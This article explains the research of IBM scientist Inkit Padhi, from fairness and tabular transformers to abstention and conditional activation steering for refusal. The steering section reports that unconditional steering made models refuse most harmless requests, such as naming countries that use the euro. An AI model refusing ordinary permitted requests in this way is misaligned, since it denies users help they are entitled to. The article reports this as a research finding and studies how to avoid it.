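# Inkit Padhi: career and research on language model safety at IBM

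## Padhi's education, career at IBM and present work

Inkit Padhi is a machine learning researcher at IBM Research. He works mainly on the safety and alignment of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and used to answer questions and follow instructions. He is best known for his work on Granite Guardian, a family of models that check prompts and answers for risks, and on conditional activation steering, a way to make a model refuse some kinds of request but not others without retraining it. He is first author of the Granite Guardian paper and second author, after Bruce W. Lee, of the paper that introduced conditional activation steering.

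The public record of Padhi's education and early career is thin. It starts in 2016, when *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, by Shi, Padhi and Knight, listed his affiliation as the University of Southern California. This does not establish that he earned a degree there, and the rest of his education is unconfirmed.

The year Padhi joined IBM is also uncertain. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science (*Inkit Padhi*), lists papers from 2017 onward with co-authors such as Igor Melnyk and Cícero Nogueira dos Santos, who recur for years afterwards, but these collaborations don't establish when he was hired. He was at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, by December 2022, according to *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022). The most recent source, *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026),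 lists him under IBM Research without a job title.

### Looking for grammar in a translation model

The 2016 study concerned neural machine translation, which at the time used a pair of networks. An encoder converts the source sentence into hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer, and a decoder produces the translation from them. "String-based" means that the system receives only sequences of words, without parse trees or labels showing which word is the verb. Shi and colleagues asked whether the encoder still learns the grammar of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate.

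They proposed two methods for detecting local syntax (facts about single words, such as part of speech) and global syntax (facts about the whole sentence). If hidden states can be used to predict a grammatical label that the system never saw, the encoder has stored that information in some readable form. The encoder had learned some kinds of syntax but missed others. Word-level properties were easier to predict from its lower layers, and sentence-level structure from its higher layers.

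A known limitation of this evidence is that a hidden state can contain information the model never uses, so a successful prediction does not prove that the translation depended on grammar. Eight years later, Padhi's work on conditional activation steering again relied on the idea that a person can read a meaningful property from a model's hidden states.

### Fairness, data work and the turn to alignment

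For several years after that, most of Padhi's papers listed in dblp are about generating or modelling image captions, tables, peptides or drug molecules. Many use transformers, the layered neural network design behind current language models, in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. He moved gradually towards trustworthy AI. He had co-authored a paper on rewriting offensive social media posts by 2018, and he was still publishing on antibody sequences in 2023.

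*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* comes from the middle of this change. Prasanna Sattigeri led the paper, and Padhi is the third of five authors. It deals with classifiers that treat groups of people differently because of their training data. Sattigeri and colleagues estimate which training examples cause the unequal treatment, since nobody knows this beforehand, and then calculate roughly what the model would have been without them. This avoids retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

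They measure unfairness mainly in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier makes a positive prediction:

$$\Delta DP = |P(\text{positive} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{positive} \mid \text{group 0})|$$

The equality of odds gap is the sum of two such differences, one among people whose true outcome is positive and one among people whose true outcome is negative.

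The method gives every training example a weight. Ordinary training sets all weights to 1, and a weight of 0 amounts to leaving the example out. No formula gives the model's parameters for every possible set of weights, but calculus gives the slope at the point where all of them equal 1. Up to a constant factor, raising the weight of example *n* moves the parameters by $-H^{-1}g_n$. Here $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Combining this with the gradient of the fairness gap $M$ gives the example's influence on the gap:

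$$I_n = -\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} g_n$$

A positive score means that the example widens the gap. The method "drops" a set of such examples without retraining by adding $H^{-1}g_m$ to the parameters for each example *m* in the set.

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that, if the linear approximation holds, dropping exactly the examples with positive influence shrinks the gap as much as dropping any set of examples could. The proof is short because each example contributes separately under this approximation. The approximation gets worse as they drop more examples, so in practice they drop only the most influential ones and choose how many by checking the gap on held-out data. To avoid computing the Hessian, whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters, they run one iterative calculation for the whole training set and then compute one dot product per example.

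The edit cut the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 on a standard dataset for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and from 0.22 to 0.01 on a dataset about public health insurance in California, with race as the attribute. Other fairness methods often balanced accuracy and fairness better when they started from the edited models than when they were used alone.

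The language experiment, which is closer to Padhi's later work, involved detecting toxic comments. The sensitive attribute was whether annotators had labelled a comment "Muslim". The base model was BERT, an early transformer. Sattigeri and colleagues froze BERT and trained only small additions to it, rather than fine-tuning it, which would have changed its weights through further training on chosen examples. With a linear classifier on top, ordinary training left a demographic parity gap of 0.246, and the additions reduced it to 0.011. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. A rival method that penalises unfairness during training reduced the gap only to 0.185.

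That is a large improvement in a poor detector. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and none of the versions tested reached 60%, so the experiment doesn't show how well the edit would work on a classifier good enough to deploy. In another version, the small addition was a few learned "trigger tokens" at the model's input. Sattigeri and colleagues judged that this worked equally well, which was true for equality of odds. For demographic parity, however, a gap of between 0.042 and 0.089 remained, and the edit lowered accuracy by about two points.

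The method also requires the original training data and access to the model's gradients, so only the developer can use it on most commercial models. Unlike some competing methods, it does not require information about anyone's group once the edited model is in use.

A year later Padhi co-wrote one of his few opinion pieces, "The incentive gap in data work in the era of large models". dblp lists it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, with Katy Ilonka Gero as first author and Padhi fourth of six. Data work here means collecting, curating and analysing data and otherwise attending to its quality. Gero and her co-authors start from the familiar complaint that people in AI keep calling for more of this work but too little of it happens. They put much of the blame on institutions and research culture, which give people little reason to do it. As one remedy, they propose presenting data work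 as more technically rigorous, to make it part of research the field already values, such as the invention of new models.

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, which the commentary cites, is a good example of what the commentary proposes. Deciding which training examples to distrust is data work, and the paper treats it as a mathematical problem, with a Hessian and a proof. But the proposal has an obvious weakness. It raises the standing of data work by making it resemble work that already has it, so someone who spends months reading and correcting records by hand would gain little.

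Synthetic data consists of training or test examples that a model produces, in place of examples collected from people. *Getting real about synthetic data ethics*, a 2024 article in *EMBO Reports*, cites the commentary and warns that enthusiasm for synthetic data may widen the gap by drawing recognition away from the people who collect and maintain datasets. Padhi's own later work uses a good deal of synthetic data. According to the abstracts on his ACL Anthology page, *Inkit Padhi*, his method for aligning a model with the values in a document relies on it, and Granite Guardian was trained on a mix of human annotations and synthetic examples. This is consistent with the commentary, since designing a good generator is the sort of technical data work it recommends, but it does little for the annotators.

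Every paper that dblp lists for Padhi in 2024 concerns the alignment, safety or reliability of models or the data behind them. He is first author of five works listed there. The two from before 2022 are about text generation and tables, and the three from 2024 onward are about value alignment and guardrails. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper on a guardrail for AI agents, led by Yue Huang. IBM Research lists it among the papers of ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

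### Trace Inversion

His most recent paper on the Anthology page appeared at the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its first author, Abinitha Gourabathina of MIT, did the work while at IBM Research, and Padhi is the second of five authors. The paper is about abstention, when a model declines to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no good answer. Models that reason step by step before answering are worse at abstaining, though they are better at many other tasks.

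Earlier methods mostly try to measure a model's confidence and have it abstain when confidence is low, but models are sometimes confidently wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues start from the idea that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one it got. For example, if a user asks when "she" won the prize without indicating who she is, the model may assume Marie Curie without saying so and give the correct date for Curie, which answers a question the user didn't ask. The same thing can happen when a question rests on a false premise or asks for an opinion as though it were a fact.

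Trace Inversion looks for this substitution in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning, the "trace".
2. The model then receives only the trace and has to reconstruct the question that it most likely answers.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the real one, and a majority vote decides. If the two differ too much, the model should abstain.

One check turns both questions into vectors and measures the angle between them. In another, the LLM judges whether they match in intent, framing and context. The third uses Granite Guardian's groundedness test, which normally checks whether the supplied documents support the claims in an answer. Here the test uses the real question as the document.

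Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method on four models from 2024 and 2025, using nine datasets that cover mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, bias and misinformation. They compared it with five other methods. Two rely on the model's confidence, one asks the model to reflect on its own answer, and two (Cooperate and Compete) use other LLMs to review the answer. They scored each method by abstain accuracy, the share of cases in which the model either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

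| Model | Best competing method, average over nine datasets | Trace Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.519 (Compete) | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.624 (Compete) | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.604 (Cooperate) | 0.733 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.648 (Compete) | 0.762 |

Trace Inversion came first in 33 of 36 settings, each pairing one model with one dataset. Its average gain over the strongest competitor in each setting was 8.7%.

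Abstain accuracy can overstate how well a model abstains, because a model that always answers and is usually right will score well. Work on detectors more often reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags). A model that never abstained would have an F1 score of zero on abstention. Another comparison in the paper partly addresses this problem. Three of the datasets include unanswerable questions, and the competing methods scored 0.14 to 0.20 lower on those on average, depending on the subject area, while Trace Inversion scored only 0.03 to 0.07 lower.

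One of the method's three losses was on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and the other two were on Knowledge Crosswords. With gpt-oss-120b, it scored 0.585 on Knowledge Crosswords, well below Cooperate's 0.704. Both datasets test what a model knows, and a model can understand a question but lack the fact needed to answer it. Its trace would then lead back to the right question, and the method would not detect a problem. That may explain the losses, although the method did well on MMLU with the other three models.

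Gourabathina and colleagues also cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not match its internal computation, so the question reconstructed from the trace may not be the one the model answered. This matters less in practice than it seems, because the method needs only that traces tend to stray from the question when the answer is going to be wrong, and on most of these datasets they evidently do. The method requires several extra model calls per question.

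## Generative models for text, images and tables, 2017 to 2023

Padhi spent most of these years on generative models, which learn from examples and produce new ones. His earliest paper on them in dblp, from 2017 with Igor Melnyk as first author, was about changing an attribute of a text without examples of the same sentence before and after the change. In 2018 he and his colleagues applied the idea to abuse on social media.

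### Rewriting offensive posts

In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018), Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi tried to turn offensive posts into inoffensive ones. Most earlier systems only detected abuse so that a site could remove the whole post. The three thought some readers would prefer a cleaned-up version, and that a person about to post an insult might accept a polite alternative. They contributed equally, and the paper lists Padhi's affiliation as IBM Watson.

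Padhi and colleagues knew of no collection of offensive posts paired with polite versions, which they would have needed to train an ordinary translation model. They instead used unpaired sentences, about 224,000 offensive and 7.1 million inoffensive ones from Reddit, and a smaller collection from Twitter. Their encoder reads a sentence and their decoder rewrites it in a requested style. During training, a classifier scores whether the output has that style. The model also has to turn its output back into the original sentence, which is hard if the output has lost the original's content.

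They compared it with a 2017 system by Shen and colleagues:

| Dataset | System | Rewrites classified as inoffensive | Content preservation (1 is best) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Shen and colleagues | 87.66% | 0.894 | 93.59 |
| Reddit | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.54% | 0.933 | 115.75 |
| Twitter | Shen and colleagues | 95.36% | 0.891 | 90.97 |
| Twitter | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.63% | 0.947 | 162.75 |

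The new system scored worse on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Melnyk and colleagues attributed this to a frequent mistake: the model replaced swear words with the same harmless word almost everywhere. One output was "what big century are you living in?"

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the classifier that had sorted the posts into two groups also graded the rewrites. When the team removed both the back-translation step and the attention mechanism, which lets the decoder consult individual words of the input, accuracy on Twitter rose to 100% but perplexity rose to 752, so a system can evidently score well on accuracy with very bad sentences. The method also works only when particular words are offensive, so it can't handle insults made of ordinary words. Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), in *Towards A Friendly Online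 Community*, later built a different rewriting system that did better than earlier style-transfer models in human evaluations.

### Feature matching

A common way to train an image generator at the time was the generative adversarial network (GAN). It pairs the generator with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. What each network has to learn changes as the other improves, and training is often unstable.

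In *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features* (2019), dos Santos, Mroueh and colleagues trained an image generator without a discriminator. Padhi was one of four equal contributors. They froze a network already trained to classify photographs, ran the real images through it once, and recorded the mean and variance of its features, the numbers it computes at each layer. They then trained the generator to turn random noise into images whose features, computed by the same frozen network, had means and variances close to the recorded ones.

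Padhi, Dognin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching*, extended this to text by matching the statistics separately at each token position. The generator *G*, with parameters θ, minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\|\mu^{j,t}_{\text{data}}-\mu^{j,t}_{G}(\theta)\right\|^2+\left\|\sigma^{j,t}_{\text{data}}-\sigma^{j,t}_{G}(\theta)\right\|^2$$

where μ is the mean and σ the variance of the features at layer *j* and position *t*. The image version is the same without *t*. Only θ changes during training, so this is ordinary minimisation towards a fixed target, with no opponent.

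On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the image method reached an Inception Score of 8.27 (higher is better), compared with 7.90 for the best rival trained without labels. Part of that lead came from a stronger generator. With a simpler one, the method was behind the same rival on another standard measure, the Fréchet distance between real and generated images (20.9 against 18.9, lower is better). The choice of frozen network mattered even more. Features from a classifier gave an Inception Score of 7.88, while features from a network of the same design trained only to compress and reconstruct images gave 4.95. The method therefore avoids adversarial training by using features from a classifier that was itself trained on many labelled photographs.

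Text adds a difficulty because training needs a gradient to pass through the choice of each word, and that choice is all-or-nothing. Padhi and colleagues had the generator output a probability for every word in the vocabulary, then fed the frozen network an average of the word vectors weighted by those probabilities. Real text has exactly one word in each position, so a discriminator could easily learn to detect these averages, whereas a frozen network can't because it is no longer being trained.

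They tested the method on image captions and news sentences, using BERT as the frozen network. One measure was BLEU-4, which is based on how many sequences of up to four words the output shares with real text. On captions, the method scored 0.277, against 0.026 for the best of five GANs and 0.308 for real captions. On news, it scored 0.204, against 0.024 for the best GAN and 0.356 for real text.

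These margins are very large, but none of the systems had the pre-training that GANs for text usually rely on, and the comparison included no ordinary language model. The output was also repetitive. Self-BLEU, which measures how much sentences resemble one another, was 0.888 for generated news sentences and 0.289 for real ones.

The more convincing result is on style transfer, which meant turning positive restaurant and shop reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Feature matching got the sentiment right 92.9% of the time, with a BLEU score of 23.7 against human-written rewrites. One competitor had a higher accuracy of 95.7%, but its BLEU score was only 2.5, so it had mostly lost the content. Adding the back-translation loss from the work on offensive posts raised feature matching's accuracy to 96.4% and its BLEU score to 24.5.

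### Captions for photographs taken by blind people

In 2020 an IBM team entered the VizWiz captioning challenge. For *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari and colleagues (2020) had collected over 39,000 such images, each with five captions. *Image Captioning as an Assistive Technology* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2020) describes the IBM entry. Padhi and Youssef Mroueh were among its seven equal contributors.

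The photographs were often blurred, badly lit or off-centre, and about 28% had rotation problems. The captions also had to be useful. Someone holding up a medicine box wants to know what the label says, and a caption that mentions only a box is no help. The team therefore combined three sources of information in a transformer:

- **Image features** came from a network trained on billions of Instagram pictures. These suited phone photographs and raised the main score by about 10 points over a more usual network.
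- **Text in the image** came from a reader that tried all four orientations and kept the one with the most recognisable words.
- **Objects** came from a detector that covered 80 categories.

A copy mechanism let the decoder insert a detected word into the caption even if the word never appeared in the training captions. This is how one generated caption included the brand name "bemiks".

Reading text in the images helped most. An ensemble using image features alone scored 66.8 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives rare words more weight. Adding text raised the score to 72.5, while adding objects instead raised it only to 67.0. The final entry combined 90 models and came first with 81.04. The second-place entry scored 77.70 but was slightly ahead of IBM on two other measures, according to the leaderboard in the team's announcement, *Winner of VizWiz Grand Challenge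 2020* (2020). On images without text, IBM's system scored just below a rival, SRC-B (59.80 against 60.43). It scored only 41.31 on the hardest quarter of the images, though that was still the best among the entries compared.

### Tabular transformers

Padhi led the main paper of this period, *Tabular Transformers for Modeling Multivariate Time Series* (Padhi, Schiff and colleagues, 2020), and six of his captioning co-authors also worked on it. The paper deals with tables whose rows are events in order, such as card payments. It appeared at ICASSP 2021, a signal processing conference.

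A text model fits this kind of data badly because text is a single sequence of words from one vocabulary. In a table, the fields within a row depend on one another, and each row depends on the rows before it. Some fields are categories, and others are numbers that can take almost any value. Writing the rows out as text is also wasteful. According to NVIDIA's *Build Your Own Transaction Foundation Model for Financial Intelligence*, a general-purpose tokenizer splits one card transaction into roughly 39 tokens, most of them for commas and dollar signs.

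Padhi and colleagues built one model, TabBERT, to learn useful representations of such rows, and another, TabGPT, to generate new ones. Suppose that someone pays $23.40 by chip at a bakery in Tulsa at 8:15 on a Tuesday. TabBERT handles the payment as follows:

1. **Fields become tokens.** Each field has its own small vocabulary. "Chip" and the bakery's name are already categories. The amount is a number, so the system sorts it into a range, and $23.40 might become the token for "$20 to $25".
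2. **One transformer encodes the row.** This "field transformer" relates the tokens of the payment to one another, so the representation of the amount can reflect the fact that the merchant is a bakery. It outputs a vector for each field, and the system joins these into a single vector for the payment.
3. **Another transformer encodes the sequence.** It takes that vector together with the vectors for nine neighbouring payments by the same user. If the payment just before was in Lisbon, the representation of the Tulsa payment can now reflect that.
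4. **The model fills in gaps.** During training, the system hides 15% of the fields in the ten rows. If it hides the bakery amount, the model must give a probability to every amount range. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one, so a probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 about 0.11.

This training needs no labels because the answers are already in the table. TabGPT does not use the two-level design. It takes the rows joined end to end, with a separator between them, and learns to predict what comes next. Given the first payment in a group of ten, it generates the other nine.

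Public data on real card payments is scarce and usually heavily anonymised, so the team used a rule-based generator to create and release a dataset of 24 million transactions from 20,000 users, with 12 fields each. The team split the transactions into groups of ten, which gave 2.4 million samples, and 29,342 of these counted as fraudulent. The test set held 480,000 of the 2.4 million samples. The pollution data were real measurements from 12 sites in Beijing, with about 35,000 rows per site and 11 fields per row. The team trained on 45,000 samples and tested on 15,000, predicting the concentration of two sizes of airborne particle.

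In both tasks, the team froze TabBERT, fed its output to a small prediction network, and compared the results with those of the same network given the raw fields. They tried two such networks, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM, which reads the rows in order.

| Input | Prediction network | Fraud, F1 score (higher is better) | Pollution, root-mean-square error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
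| Raw fields | MLP | 0.74 | 38.5 |
| Raw fields | LSTM | 0.83 | 43.3 |
| TabBERT | MLP | 0.76 | 34.2 |
| TabBERT | LSTM | 0.86 | 32.8 |

TabBERT improved the results in every test, but it raised the fraud score by only 0.02 or 0.03, while switching from the MLP to the LSTM added about 0.1. The fraudulent transactions also came from a rule-based generator, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the model would detect real fraud. The pollution result is stronger evidence because the data is real and the best error fell by about 15%. Neither comparison includes gradient-boosted decision trees, which were a standard choice for tabular data.

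For TabGPT, the team trained a separate model on each of two users with about 60,000 transactions apiece. It measured the distance between two sets of transactions by comparing their TabBERT vectors. The models picked up individual habits, as the generated data was only 23 from the real data for one user and 49 for the other, while the two real users were 493 apart.

Padhi and colleagues presented this as a way to protect privacy, since a bank could share generated records instead of real ones. Their measurements don't support that claim, because they show only that the generated records are close to the real ones, and a model that had memorised a customer's payments would also score very well.

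Padhi was one of two corresponding authors on a follow-up, *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues, 2023). It addresses this risk by scoring synthetic data on privacy as well as on fidelity, usefulness, fairness and robustness. The privacy checks count exact copies of real records and measure how close the synthetic records come to real ones. Users choose a weight for each dimension, and a weighted geometric mean combines the scores, so a score near zero on any dimension with substantial weight drags down the total. The card data was one of the test cases.

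Other groups kept the two-level design and worked on its weak points. In *One Transformer for All Time Series*, Luetto, Garuti and colleagues (2023) objected that TabBERT groups numbers into ranges before processing them and requires every row to have the same fields, although a shop payment records a location and a cash withdrawal may not. Their model removed both restrictions and beat TabBERT in all their tests. *Fine-grained Attention in Hierarchical Transformers for Tabular Time-series* (2024) described a model in which each field can attend to fields in other rows as well as its own. *TREASURE* (2025) described Visa's own transformer for payments, which also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks send when they decline a card.

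The dataset has also remained in use. NVIDIA trained a newer transformer on it and then tested fraud detection with boosted trees. Average precision, which reflects how well a system ranks fraud above ordinary payments, was 0.124 with hand-made features, 0.012 with the transformer's vectors alone, and 0.176 with both. Padhi and colleagues had suggested that TabBERT's features could replace hand-made ones. NVIDIA used a different model, but its result suggests that learned features work better as an addition.

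### Molecules and token order

MoLFormer applied masked-token training to chemistry. Ross, Belgodere and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties*, in 2022. Padhi was fourth of six authors, and Jerret Ross and Payel Das were the corresponding authors. After fine-tuning, MoLFormer came first on three of six classification benchmarks and a close second on the others. Models given a molecule's three-dimensional shape were still roughly 8 to 10 times better at predicting its energy.

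Amirhossein Kazemnejad of Mila and McGill University led *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), with Padhi as second of five authors. The paper examines positional encoding, the information about token order that developers usually add to a transformer. The team trained models on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting, and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen. For most of the tasks the team generated itself, training lengths went up to 20 and test lengths up to 40. Models with no positional encoding did best overall. They can manage without it because each token in a GPT-style model can draw only on earlier tokens, and the team proved that the first layer can work out positions from that alone. Rotary encoding, which MoLFormer and many language models use, was among the worst. The ranking may not hold for large models trained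 on ordinary text, because these models had only about 107 million weights and the team trained each from scratch on a single task.

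## Changing a model's behaviour by training on documents and by conditional steering

In 2024 Padhi worked on two ways to make a model follow an organisation's own rules. The first is to train the model on examples made from the organisation's documents. The second is to alter the model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights.

### Training on documents

Developers usually align a model with examples that people have written or ranked. These are expensive, and few organisations have them, but many have a code of conduct. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, used a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, to turn such a document into training data for a smaller one, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

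1. A program splits the document into passages.
2. Mixtral writes questions about each passage and answers them from that passage. Fine-tuning then teaches Mistral to give similar answers.
3. For passages that express values, Mixtral also writes questions with two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicts it. A second round of training, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the faithful answer relative to the other.

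The team tried this on IBM's business conduct guidelines and on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 46 pages of guidelines yielded about 287,000 synthetic examples. A judge model, Prometheus-2, compared answers from five versions of Mistral in pairs. The version with both rounds of training won 61.5% of its comparisons on the guidelines and 64.0% on the Declaration. A version trained on the raw text won 52.4% and 49.7% when it used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Adding RAG to the fully trained version unexpectedly cut its win rate on the guidelines to 39.0%.

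The team considered a human study infeasible, so these results depend on the judge, which was sensitive to the order of the answers. On the Declaration, when the judge compared the versions with one and two rounds of training, whichever version's answer came first won. The test questions also came from the same generator as the training data, and the comparison left out the original Mistral, so the win rates don't show how much the training improved it.

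The method fits into a larger plan that Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues had set out a few months earlier in *Alignment Studio* (2024). Padhi was one of the paper's 19 authors. The plan was meant to let companies align the models they deploy to their own rules, so that a grocer's chatbot, for example, never mentions poisonous foods. "Framers" turn a policy document into training data, "Instructors" fine-tune the model, and "Auditors" look for failures.

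Padhi also led *ComVas* (Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, 2024), a demonstration that lets individual users choose which values shape the answers they get. The team trained five models, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a sixth that merges their answers according to the user's choice. They evaluated it only by word overlap with human answers, which is weak evidence that the answers reflect the chosen values. In their own example, a user who has chosen care and fairness asks about a partner's threat of suicide, and the merged answer leaves out the care model's advice to take such threats seriously.

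### Ordinary steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) took the other approach in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, which appeared at ICLR 2025. Lee, of the University of Pennsylvania, led the work with six co-authors from IBM. They set out to control refusal, in which a model declines a request it could carry out. This differs from the abstention that Trace Inversion is meant to produce.

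Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. At each chosen layer, the hidden state $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the behaviour vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If $v$ points from hidden states typical of compliance towards those typical of refusal, adding enough of it makes the model refuse. Too little has no effect, and too much can make the output incoherent.

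Because $\alpha v$ is the same for every prompt, it pushes the model towards refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Under ordinary steering, for example, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a condition vector, which the system compares with the model's hidden states to decide whether to apply the behaviour vector. Such requests could also be blocked by a guardrail model, which checks prompts or answers for defined risks. Conditional steering, however, needs no second model because it uses hidden states that the first model already computes.

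### Extracting the two vectors

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, the team took 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and combined each with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. For instance, "Explain dark matter" appears once with "Sorry I can't" and once with "Sure! Let me". The team ran the resulting 10,000 pairs through the model and averaged the hidden states over the opening of the answer, where the two examples in a pair differ.

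For the condition vector, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless Alpaca prompts and averaged over the whole prompt.

In both cases, the team then subtracts the mean of all the examples at each layer and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data varies most. That direction becomes the layer's vector.

For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and two harmful prompts give (5, 1) and (5, 3) while two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The mean is (3, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, −1), (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). The first number varies by 2 in either direction and the second only by 1, so the first principal component is (1, 0), the direction that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

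However, the method doesn't use the labels to find this direction. If the second number had varied by 3 either way, the component would have been (0, 1), which doesn't separate the groups. The examples therefore have to differ more in the property of interest than in anything else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (*SteeringSafety*, 2025) suggest that this may be why steering vectors found by principal component analysis sometimes have unwanted effects, although they didn't test that explanation separately.

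### The conditional rule

With a condition vector $c$, the update becomes

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha v$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the projection of $h$ onto $c$, the part of the hidden state that lies along the condition vector. The function sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. When $f$ is 0, the hidden state doesn't change.

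The formula looks more complicated than it is. The projection is

$$p = \frac{c\cdot h}{|c|^2}\,c$$

so $h\cdot p = (c\cdot h)^2/|c|^2$ and $|p| = |c\cdot h|/|c|$. Putting these into the definition of cosine similarity gives

$$\text{sim}(h,p) = \frac{h\cdot p}{|h|\,|p|} = \frac{|c\cdot h|}{|h|\,|c|} = |\cos(h,c)|$$

The rule thus measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the condition vector, regardless of whether they point in the same or opposite directions.

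If $h = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, the projection of $h$ onto $c$ is (3, 0), and the similarity between $h$ and its projection is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the system steers. With $\alpha = 2$ and $v = (0, 1)$, the new hidden state is (3, 6). A prompt with $h = (1, 4)$ has a similarity of about 0.24, so the system does not steer.

In practice, the team first applied tanh to each entry of the projection to make the behaviour more predictable. This doesn't change the score in this example, but it can when the entries of $c$ differ in size.

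In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones, so the system steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048 rather than above it. The invented prompts show how this can happen. If the first number in all four were 6 lower, the condition vector would be the same, because the method subtracts the mean before extracting the vector. But the first number would be −1 for the harmful prompts and −5 for the harmless ones. The check doesn't subtract the mean, so the harmless prompts would have the higher similarity.

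A grid search tries many combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction for the check, and keeps the one with the best F1 score for separating harmful from harmless training prompts. The system runs the check once, as it reads the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the behaviour vector at the chosen steering layers for every token of the answer. It would therefore miss a harmful answer to a prompt that didn't meet the condition.

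### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
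| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

The condition kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all of the increase in refusals of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The smallest Qwen model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts and slightly fewer of the harmless ones. The team says most of its experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

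The test was easy, though. According to the paper's appendix, the team made the harmful training prompts by having a model write variations on each prompt in Sorry-Bench. The test prompts came from the same benchmark, so the training data probably included prompts very similar to them, even if it didn't include the test prompts themselves. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that were easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

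The team also counted refusals generously. Besides using a classifier, it counted any answer containing certain words or phrases, such as "harmful", "illegal" or "consequences", as a refusal. A model that complied with a harmful request but added a warning could therefore count as having refused.

### Combining and reversing conditions

A company may want to block particular subjects instead of harm in general. Lee and colleagues extracted separate condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They got the examples by having GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions for each subject. For legal opinions, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law".

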